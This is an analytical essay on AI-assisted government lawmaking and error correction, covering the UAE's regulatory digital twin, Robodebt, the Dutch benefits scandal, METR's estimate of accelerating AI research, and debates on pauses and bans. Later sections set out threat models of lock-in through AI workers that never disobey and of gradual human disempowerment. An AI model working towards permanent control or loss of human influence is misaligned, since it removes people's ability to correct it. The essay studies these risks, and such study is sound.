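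In January 2026 the UAE government published a white paper written with Presight, an Emirati AI company, and the consultancy PwC. According to the General Secretariat's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), it proposes a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin", a live copy of all the country's rules, linked to enforcement and the courts.

According to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said on 20 November 2026 that the government was still developing the system and aimed to make it available to federal and local bodies the following year. The system therefore has no operating record to show whether its simulations are accurate or its measurements detect bad laws.

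Other parts of the UAE's programme are further along. In September the Cabinet approved the use of a separate AI adviser, with 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws, make recommendations to ministers and follow up on their decisions (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). The clearest practical result Al Hammadi described came from an older method, a "legislation lab" that lets companies try out new technology when existing law stands in the way. Driverless vehicles now operate commercially after trials there.

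### Robodebt

Two older scandals over welfare payments show more about how automation affects error correction. Australia's system applied a simple rule and the Dutch one gave each application a risk score, so neither resembled a modern language model.

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held mostly annual figures. The system spread the annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what each person had reported.

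Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The system would divide the annual figure by 26 fortnights and treat this person as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. It would then calculate a debt unless the person could find old payslips to disprove it. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year, while the automated scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week at its peak.

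Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that the law did not allow officials to calculate debts this way. The scheme started as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. Within months, journalists and welfare groups had publicly explained the averaging error. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, the ruling did not bind or alert anyone else. A royal commission later found that officials had also misled the Ombudsman's office.

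The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, and announced refunds the following May. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

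The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked some of the claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the statistical model the authority used from 2013 to choose which claims to check. The model learned from past applications and scored new ones for the risk of error, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of why the model had selected them.

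The model caused only part of the damage. Fraud teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their clients. Under a harsh reading of the law, a parent who had not paid a small part of the childcare costs could be required to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

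A legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote in March 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully in one large case and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's handling of the same case that August. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still processing compensation claims.

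### Measuring more without being misled

A system that worked as the UAE intends might have revealed the Australian problem sooner. Al Hammadi says it will connect laws with court judgments, government services and the public's opinions. Software that linked each tribunal ruling to the rule in dispute could have shown senior officials that the same legal objection kept succeeding. Language models can also read thousands of complaints and find harm that is missing from ordinary statistics because nobody had thought to measure it.

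Al Hammadi also wants people to be able to contest decisions. If an AI agent issues a business licence, for example, she thinks the applicant should know who is responsible and be able to object to a mistaken or biased decision. That protects the applicant, but Robodebt shows that a successful appeal can correct one case and leave the rule in force.

More measurement can also create new mistakes. The UAE's system would judge new laws against defined metrics, according to *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. People whose careers or businesses depend on a metric learn to satisfy it. English ambulance services, for example, had a target of reaching most life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found evidence that staff in about a third of services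 had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

AI could help auditors spot a suspicious number of ambulances arriving in seven minutes and 59 seconds when the target is eight minutes. It could also help a company work out which transactions a government database monitors and arrange its business to look compliant. Companies have more to gain from doing this when the database triggers enforcement automatically.

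*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the UAE government wants AI agents, which can carry out tasks independently, to transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years. The government also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%. An office under pressure could meet the first target by relabelling software it already has as AI agents, much as some Tanzanian officials relabelled existing settlements as planned villages.

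False alarms are another drawback of watching everything. Suppose a government has 1,000 rules, 50 of which do harm, and its system flags 80% of the harmful rules and 5% of the harmless ones. The system would raise 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. The government would find most of its harmful rules, but only if it had enough staff to investigate about 88 alarms, more than half of them false. If it ran the check every week, staff might start to ignore the results.

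### When many rules change together

To find out whether a rule caused an improvement, analysts need to know who was subject to it and when. A live copy of the law could record this very well. The UAE also has comparison groups, because its emirates make some of their own laws and its financial free zones have separate commercial rules. If one emirate adopted a licensing reform six months before another, analysts could compare new businesses in the two places. But a comprehensive plan that changed local and federal law on the same day would remove that comparison.

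Faster legislation makes it harder to tell which version of a rule caused which result. If the government cut a ten-month legislative cycle by 70%, to three months, officials could revise a rule up to four times in the year its effects take to appear. Better software could only partly separate the effects of the different versions.

Automatic enforcement can also make it harder to tell whether a change to a rule worked. Suppose companies have widely ignored a safety rule, and the government rewrites it and connects it to an inspection database in the same month. If accidents then fall, the new wording may have helped, or companies may simply have started to obey the rule. The government could separate the two effects by connecting the old rule to the database first.

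A digital twin's errors may also go unnoticed if officials use it both to predict a reform's effect and to judge the result. Suppose the twin predicts that 1,000 businesses will open each month without a reform and 1,050 with it. The reform goes ahead and 1,050 open each month, so it appears to have worked. But the economy has also improved, and 1,050 would have opened anyway. The prediction was right only because the twin's forecast without the reform was 50 too low and its estimate of the reform's effect was 50 too high. A comparison with a free zone that kept the old rule could expose these errors. The Jerusalem Post reported doubts among outside researchers in 2025 about whether AI was reliable enough to predict the effects of laws. Forecasts have improved since, but officials still need an independent comparison.

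### Officials who approve what a system recommends

Like Mao in 1959, ministers reviewing a policy often depend on subordinates who have reasons to hide its failures. An AI program has no career to protect, so if it could read the original records, it might give ministers a franker account, and it could do so every month instead of once every five years. The Cabinet's AI adviser, which is meant to follow up on decisions, could do this if ministers wanted it to.

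The UAE also promises that a person will approve each law. The protection this gives depends on what that person knows and how closely they look. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications could see that the model had flagged a family but not why, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

People can also become less alert when they have an automated aid. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. When a usually reliable aid failed to alert students to an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid.

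Officials do not always defer to software, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, one with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not, perhaps because the benefits scandal had made them more careful. But the experiments tested single decisions about invented cases, and officials who approve similar drafts every day may become less attentive.

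A 70% shorter cycle could also let the UAE issue more than three times as many laws a year. If it did, the same reviewers would have less than a third as much time for each law.

AI can also reduce the number of independent opinions. Suppose three departments read a draft law separately and each has a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three rely on one AI summary that has an 80% chance of including the flaw, the chance falls to 80%, even though the AI is better than any one department. If they read the draft themselves before consulting the AI, and its errors are independent of theirs, the chance rises to about 99%. Officials should therefore form their own view of a draft before they see the AI's summary.

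The UAE has few outside bodies that could correct a government mistake. Its Federal National Council debates laws but cannot block them, and voters choose only half of its 40 members. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that the government has combined AI oversight, digital government and data regulation in one authority, under the minister responsible for AI. A single authority may solve technical problems faster, but it has less reason than a separate regulator to publicise failures in the government's AI programme.

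A federal decree-law issued in December 2026 adds some safeguards. According to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), the decree-law lets agencies use AI in their decisions without amending each law separately, but does not let AI replace an official's discretion. Agencies must assess the risks, provide human review in proportion to those risks, and tell people when AI has played a substantial part in a decision that has legal effects for them.

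The decree-law exempts AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions and cannot act on its own. An ordinary drafting assistant might therefore be exempt, even though a flaw in a draft law can affect far more people than a flaw in one licence decision. The regulatory intelligence system may be covered, since Al Hammadi says it will use AI agents.

### Repealing a rule and repairing the harm

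A good map of how laws connect should make mistakes easier to reverse. Pinsent Masons notes that the UAE's system would reveal "gaps, conflicts and redundancies" that are hard to find by ordinary methods. That could help with policy kludges, where good rules have come to depend on a bad one. An AI model could list the rules that mention the bad one, explain what each would need if it were repealed, and draft the amendments within days.

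But faster drafting would not have ended Robodebt sooner, because the government stopped using income averaging without passing any new law. It took five years to get people in authority to accept that the scheme was unlawful. Repairing the harm took even longer in the Netherlands, where officials had to reconstruct what had happened to each family.

Linked databases can make a mistake harder to reverse. Suppose an enforcement system wrongly marks 1,000 shops as unlicensed, and a government lender and the visa office both use that mark. Officials can repeal the rule that produced the marks and clear them in an afternoon. By then some owners may have lost a loan or been unable to renew an employee's visa, and clearing the mark will not restore either. The government could limit this harm by recording every decision that relied on the mark, so that it could reopen them all together.

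A government that wants to stop using an AI system also needs people who can do the work without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) studied an accounting company that stopped using software for managing fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Its employees found they had lost some of the skills the software had replaced, and had to relearn them.

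*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) measures a possible loss of skill more precisely, among Polish doctors who examine the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study did not assign AI at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The doctors had been using AI for only a few months, so legislative drafters who spent several years mainly correcting AI drafts might lose more skill. A ministry would probably notice the loss only when it tried to work without the system.

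Dependence on suppliers creates a similar difficulty. Presight and PwC helped write the UAE's white paper, and PwC also describes itself as the government's strategic partner in designing the system. FedAI, a platform the Cabinet approved in November 2026, starts with 17 national and international partners. According to Gokulan, the government wants to run at least 90% of its AI agents' models and systems on its own secure infrastructure. Both measures make it harder for one company to cut off a service, but replacing a model that thousands of government procedures relied on would still be difficult, because officials would have to retest each procedure.

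### Planning or fast incrementalism?

The UAE's design combines the coverage of comprehensive planning with the small steps of incrementalism. The digital twin is supposed to contain every relevant law, regulation and court ruling in the country. But when its measurements show a problem, the white paper suggests "targeted guidance" or "local adjustments" to existing law. One of the paper's principles also puts legislative coherence ahead of speed. The "comprehensive legislative plan" announced in 2025 sounded more like planning a whole set of laws at once.

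The UAE also took a very large step before the system existed. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that the government had already updated 90% of federal legislation, in what it calls the largest legislative reform in its history. A system that suggested regular small amendments might make later steps smaller, but it would also make them more frequent. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects companies to face faster changes in the rules.

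"Fast incrementalism" is the better description, based on the published evidence. It keeps the main benefit of incrementalism only if officials wait for the results of one change before making the next. The white paper's process for piloting new uses of AI is a safeguard for the technology and would not by itself require officials to pilot each new law.

### Mulgan's knowledge twins

Geoff Mulgan, a former head of the British prime minister's strategy unit, has proposed using AI mainly to help governments learn. In *Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, 2026), he observes that every law or spending programme rests on a belief about what causes what. He wants each ministry or agency to publish a "knowledge twin", which would set out the expected effects of its actions for anyone to examine. The twin would draw on research, new data and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down.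 Government-run language models would combine these into something officials could use.

The UAE's digital twin copies the rules, while Mulgan's would also record why a ministry expects them to work. The employment ministry's twin, for example, might include an estimate that a higher hiring subsidy should raise the share of jobseekers who find work from 50% to 52% within a year, with a list of the trials behind it. Officials could then check the results against this estimate. If the subsidy failed, they could see which assumption to investigate first, and a new minister could read the reasoning even if everyone who had designed the policy had left.

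Mulgan acknowledges that this depends on good data, and mentions Britain's recent trouble with unreliable labour market figures. He also wants outsiders to help choose the questions. In 2015 a Dutch task force invited the public to suggest questions for scientists, received 11,700 and grouped them into 140 that have guided research funding since. A ministry could use a similar process to find out which effects of its policies worry people, including some it doesn't measure.

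A practical difficulty with his proposal is that a ministry may prefer to publish vague predictions, because a precise prediction that fails gives opponents evidence to use against the ministry.

Robodebt is a harder test for the idea because critics explained the scheme's flaw early and in public, and the government still carried on for almost three more years. The scheme treated annual income as if people earned it evenly. A knowledge twin would have shown this in 2016, and any casual worker could have explained what was wrong with it. Mulgan's own model for his proposal is economic policy, where independent bodies such as Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies have the money and expertise to examine the government's assumptions. A knowledge twin would give similar bodies in welfare or health much more information, but someone would still need the power to make a ministry respond.

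## Reversibility in the transition to transformative AI

Robodebt's flaw stayed the same while the scheme ran, so a correction drafted in 2016 would still have worked in 2019. Governments may lose that advantage during a transition to transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Newer models may change a problem before officials agree on how to fix it, and a few kinds of mistake would be impossible to reverse.

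### Correcting a moving target

Incrementalism works only if a government can find and fix a mistake before the situation changes again. In a hypothetical case, a government's safety rules for AI models have a serious gap. Officials need 6 months to notice the gap, 6 to find out why it exists, 18 to agree on a new rule and 6 to put it into force, a total of 36 months. If AI progresses at 1.9 times its earlier pace, models will improve as much in those 36 months as they previously did in 68 months. To fall no further behind than before, the government would have to finish in 19 months.

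AI could speed up government too. If it halved the time for every stage except the decision, the correction would take 27 months, but in that time the models would still improve as much as they would have in 51 months at the old pace. To keep up, politicians would also have to reach agreement in about 10 months instead of 18.

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of AI capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October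 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate also covers only one company's models on tasks with clear answers, and is weak evidence of how fast the rest of society is changing.

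*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more computing power and better software, and METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. If computing power and software each used to contribute half of the progress, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software in turn requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, it must speed up by a factor of nine, the square of three.

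Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten, with wide uncertainty, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. It is as if each researcher had ten days for every day available to the officials who oversee the company.

Noticing problems is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming more difficult to measure. Outside checks can also be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but assessed the models of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the pace of progress has doubled, models may have advanced as much between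 July and the review's publication as they previously would have in more than seven months.

A company can regain some of this time by acting on forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration that applies if the company observes or expects it. Cotra reports that early in November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. Such a rule depends on the quality of the forecast, but it lets a company act before the acceleration is observed.

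Governments have a similar choice. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic, in which a lockdown works best before anyone has complete information. The case for strong intervention may therefore weaken as the evidence improves, which is Collingridge's dilemma on a shorter timetable. They also examined four sets of AI rules in the United States, China and the European Union. All four contain ways to change the rules, but none specifies what information should trigger a change. It is unclear, for example, what evidence would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its high-risk list. If officials have to settle that question after a problem appears, they will further delay what is already the slowest stage of correction.

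### Outcomes that nobody can reverse

Extinction is the extreme case. Nobody corrects a mistake that kills everyone, however well they have prepared to notice it.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, though much less serious in itself. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company can switch off a model if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but after publishing them it would have to persuade everyone with a copy to delete it. If 10,000 people each had a copy, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of deleting it, the chance that no copy survived would be about 1 in 22,000.

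The harm may still be reversible. If a released model can find flaws in hospital software, for instance, hospitals can use the same model to find and repair them, and the danger passes once they have. The release does permanent damage only if, before the repairs are finished, someone uses the model to do something that can't be undone.

### How AI could make an institution permanent

Regimes have ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, soldiers refused orders or rivals invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove all these causes. The result would be lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change an arrangement in practice, even if most of them want to.

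They first argue that the founders of an institution could record their values in great detail, perhaps by preserving digital minds that share those values and can interpret them later. Digital records needn't decay, because machines can compare several copies and restore any that differ from the majority. If an item has an independent 1% chance of error in each copy each year, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 years, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million years.

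The institution would then need workers who never disobey. Instead of depending on people, who might refuse, it could use AI systems that share the founders' values to do the work of officials, engineers, police and soldiers. To prevent drift, it could test each new system against the stored originals and replace any that had changed.

Finally, the institution has to survive attack. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself. No rival on Earth could then overthrow it, and it could spread its equipment widely enough to survive natural disasters. They conclude that it could pursue the founders' values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

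The storage step is the strongest, since computers already preserve data in this way. The step about loyal workers is much weaker. It requires a reliable solution to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and the systems must also apply those goals to situations the founders never imagined. Judges can read the same constitution and disagree about what it means. Preserved minds could give a ruling, but if every copy reaches the same mistaken conclusion, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

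To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must also keep its yearly risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million. But a lock-in of a few centuries would be bad enough for the people living under it, and a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 gives an even chance of lasting almost 700 years.

The political premise is doubtful too. If several powers with their own AI systems remained in competition, each might have to change its institutions to keep up. The founders might also include a procedure for amendment. Finnveden and colleagues set out to show that lock-in is technically feasible, which doesn't make it likely. Their argument is still uncomfortable for AI safety, because better alignment makes AI less likely to take control from people but also a more reliable tool for people who want permanent control.

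### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual adaptation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that societies will have so little time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products. Each takes longer than the last. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around it, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

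If they are right, METR's estimate describes only the fastest of these processes. A hospital has to test a system on its own patients and train its staff, and regulators may insist that it go slowly, so it does not reorganise twice as fast when the models improve twice as fast. Governments would then have decades to correct their mistakes in roughly the usual way.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use that time to build resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks. These measures would spread the work of noticing and repairing mistakes among many organisations, much as Lindblom's watchdogs do. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI, because it fails everywhere at once if someone steals or copies a model.

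*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could spread gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies. A more specific difficulty is that some users don't have to wait for slow institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. AI companies don't have to wait long either, since they can use a new model in their own research before they sell it. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has already done this.

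They cautiously recommend that governments promote the release of open weights, but prepare to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But a government that changes course can stop only future releases. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that open models are just months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain little time. That is a good reason to invest in defences whatever happens, but a weaker reason to release the next model now, because a few months' delay helps defenders more if AI is also speeding up their work.

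The case for gradual adaptation is more convincing for jobs and public services than for attacks or AI research itself, because organisations have to change before AI can have its full effect on jobs and services.

### Decisions that may not wait

By contrast, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves very rapidly because AI does the research.

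MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century sped up tenfold. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "filled with far more risks". To show what happens when technology speeds up but people don't, MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a century of ordinary technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

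Many decisions could wait until people have superintelligent advisers they can trust, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some cannot. A challenge may arrive before those advisers do, or the chance to deal with it may disappear early. Early choices set precedents, and new institutions take years to build. People may also find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know who will benefit. For example, two governments that are equally likely to lead in AI might agree now to share its benefits, while a government that already has a clear lead would have much less reason to sign.

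The best objection is that early preparation requires knowledge nobody has yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work to begin now on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space. A government in 2026 has no experience with either, and if it wrote detailed rules, the precedents that MacAskill and Moorhouse value could entrench a mistake. Uncertainty about the future has long been a problem for comprehensive planning, and it remains one even when time is short.

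Some of their other proposals need less foresight. They suggest keeping data centres and the chip supply chain spread across several democratic countries, so that no single government or company can easily take control. That would leave later governments more options whether or not the intelligence explosion comes. More sites would also give thieves more places from which to steal a model's weights, but a country could close a badly protected site far more easily than it could dislodge someone who already controlled every site.

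### Small steps towards a loss of influence

Both positions allow ordinary, step-by-step decisions about how to use AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such decisions could lead to an irreversible loss of human influence without any AI system seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Each time AI replaces people in one of these roles, these institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Each replacement can still make sense, because AI is cheaper or better, and a company or country that refuses may lose to one that doesn't. The changes also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and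 win rules that let them automate further.

Gradual automation could defeat error correction, as a hypothetical country illustrates. A general strike there would stop 60% of production, but automation lowers that share by 4 percentage points a year. The government gives in to any strike that would stop more than 20%. For nine years, the public can force the government to reverse any policy it hates. In the tenth, a strike would stop only 20% of production, so the government can ignore it. That year brings no more automation than the first did, and nobody decides to disempower the public.

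This challenges incrementalism more directly than lock-in by a world government does, because it requires no large step. It resembles the fishing quota that rises a little each year. But a government can still change its policy after a fishery is depleted, whereas here the public loses the power to demand a change.

Critics can answer that people's influence doesn't depend only on their work. Pensioners in democracies vote, own property and have a great deal of political power. People would also have their own AI assistants, which could warn them and help them organise while they could still resist. But pensioners live in states that still need other citizens' labour, so they are weak evidence about a state that needs no one's labour. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil have less reason to bargain with taxpayers, although they disagree about how strong this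 effect is.

Nobody has measured how much of the public's influence comes from its usefulness and how much comes from laws and habits that might outlast that usefulness. The argument therefore describes a plausible mechanism, but its speed is unknown. It also suggests things governments could measure, such as the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on wages.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, also warns that market dominance or institutional routine can put AI on a course that small adjustments can't undo. He proposes treating each regulation as an intervention that officials monitor and revise. That should help with most of the harm he describes, such as when companies comply with the wording of a rule but move the risk elsewhere. It will help in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only if officials revise the rules while the public can still force them to.

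### The long reflection and Hanson's reply

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity put off irreversible choices until it knows more. It would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a long period working out what kind of future is best before making those choices. MacAskill also describes this "long reflection" as an ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but doubts that the world would fully achieve it. He thinks a society open to many moral views and ways of living is a more realistic aim. The argument for both is option value, since they would keep humanity's long-term choices open. If the future could last for millions of years, a century's delay would use up very little of it.

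The economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2021 blog post that the long reflection was a "crazy bad idea". He pointed out that irreversible change is normal, because millions of small, local choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could undo without enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something close to a strong world government to control those choices all over the world. Such a government might stifle the experiments that people learn from, and its rulers might never agree that the time for reflection was over.

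The lock-in argument strengthens Hanson's reply. Finnveden and colleagues' hardest political premise was that most of the world's powers had set up an institution no rival could overthrow. A government able to enforce the long reflection would be such an institution. If it used AGI to enforce the reflection, a temporary restraint might become permanent.

Defenders could propose banning only a short list of irreversible acts, such as claiming other star systems or creating a government that nobody can amend, which would need much less policing. But a short list would miss the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because none of the steps looks irreversible when someone takes it. A list long enough to cover those steps would again require the government that Hanson fears. The short list still seems better, since it would prevent some permanent mistakes and leave people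 free to notice and argue about the others.

### Nineteen days without two models

Governments have begun to intervene much more immediately. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

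In one sense, this policy was highly reversible. The models were still on the company's servers, so access could end and resume without anyone rebuilding anything. Customers lost 19 days of use, and some of their delayed work may have been worth a great deal, but most could continue from where they had stopped. The same order would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

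The power that the government used has proved more durable than the order. An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Companies have good reason to treat such requests as orders after seeing the government remove a competitor's models.

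Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated something like this in their essay, published a few weeks before the withdrawal. They describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies that would not themselves commit the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. They warn that such restrictions tend to escalate, because the capabilities soon become available elsewhere and the government has to control more and more to keep up.

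One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own historical examples shows that escalation can stop. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions. But Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that bombings after the invention of dynamite led to an expansion of federal surveillance, which the country came to accept.

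To learn from the June withdrawal, outsiders would need to know what harm the government expected and whether the 19 days helped prevent it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Without such information, officials could make the wrong decision about whether to repeat an order.

### Whether a ban is the cautious choice

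A permanent ban would go much further. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and should develop other kinds of AI instead. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

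The Act would be a very large change in policy, since American companies may now develop almost any model they like. But it could leave the world much as it is, because it would keep society closer to conditions that people have experienced. In Callander's model, uncertainty grows with distance from what a government has tried. Supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore both say that they are being cautious, because a world with superintelligence is further from experience than a world without it, but no government has experience of policing AI research across a whole country.

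The value of pausing AI development depends on how far ahead people look and on whether the pause makes AI safer. Suppose the world's benefits are 100 a year now and would be 150 a year with advanced AI, but there is some chance that building it will end everything. A ten-year pause gives up about 10 × 50 = 500. If research during the pause lowers the risk by one percentage point, it saves 0.01 × 150 × N, where N is the number of years people count. That comes to 150 over 100 years, which is less than the pause gives up, but 1,500 over 1,000 years, which is three times what it gives up. If the research doesn't lower the risk, the pause isn't worthwhile over any number of years.

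A pause in AI development might raise the risk. If computer chips kept improving and developers could use them all as soon as the pause ended, several years' progress could arrive within months, which would leave less time to correct mistakes. A pause in one country could also let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Limits on computing power might reduce the first danger, and an international agreement might reduce the second, but both would need inspections that some governments would resist.

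Congress could repeal the ban by passing another statute, but the ban's effects would be harder to undo. Researchers would have moved to other work or other countries, and officials in the new department would have reasons to defend its existence. Repeal would not help people who had already died of a disease that AI might have helped to cure. If a foreign rival had built superintelligence in the meantime, repeal might make no difference. Permission would be even harder to reverse if it led to extinction or lock-in, but that comparison depends on how likely those outcomes are, which the two sides dispute.

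The Act's prohibition on precursors shows how hard it is to set a ban early enough to work. A ban on only finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce, but a ban on its precursors has to define them, and Reason objects that the Act's definition already covers current systems. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. Yet METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, even though it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. A ban on AI that improves itself without human help would therefore not have affected that acceleration, while banning all AI help with AI research would prohibit much of AI companies' everyday programming.

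## How to plan with AI and keep the ability to correct

For most policies, a government can use AI to study a whole problem while committing only to steps that it can revise. Water and flood planners already work this way, because they build things that last for decades without knowing how the climate will change. Some policies leave less room for this approach. Congress can't, for example, try out a ban on superintelligence in one state first.

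### Testing a plan against many futures

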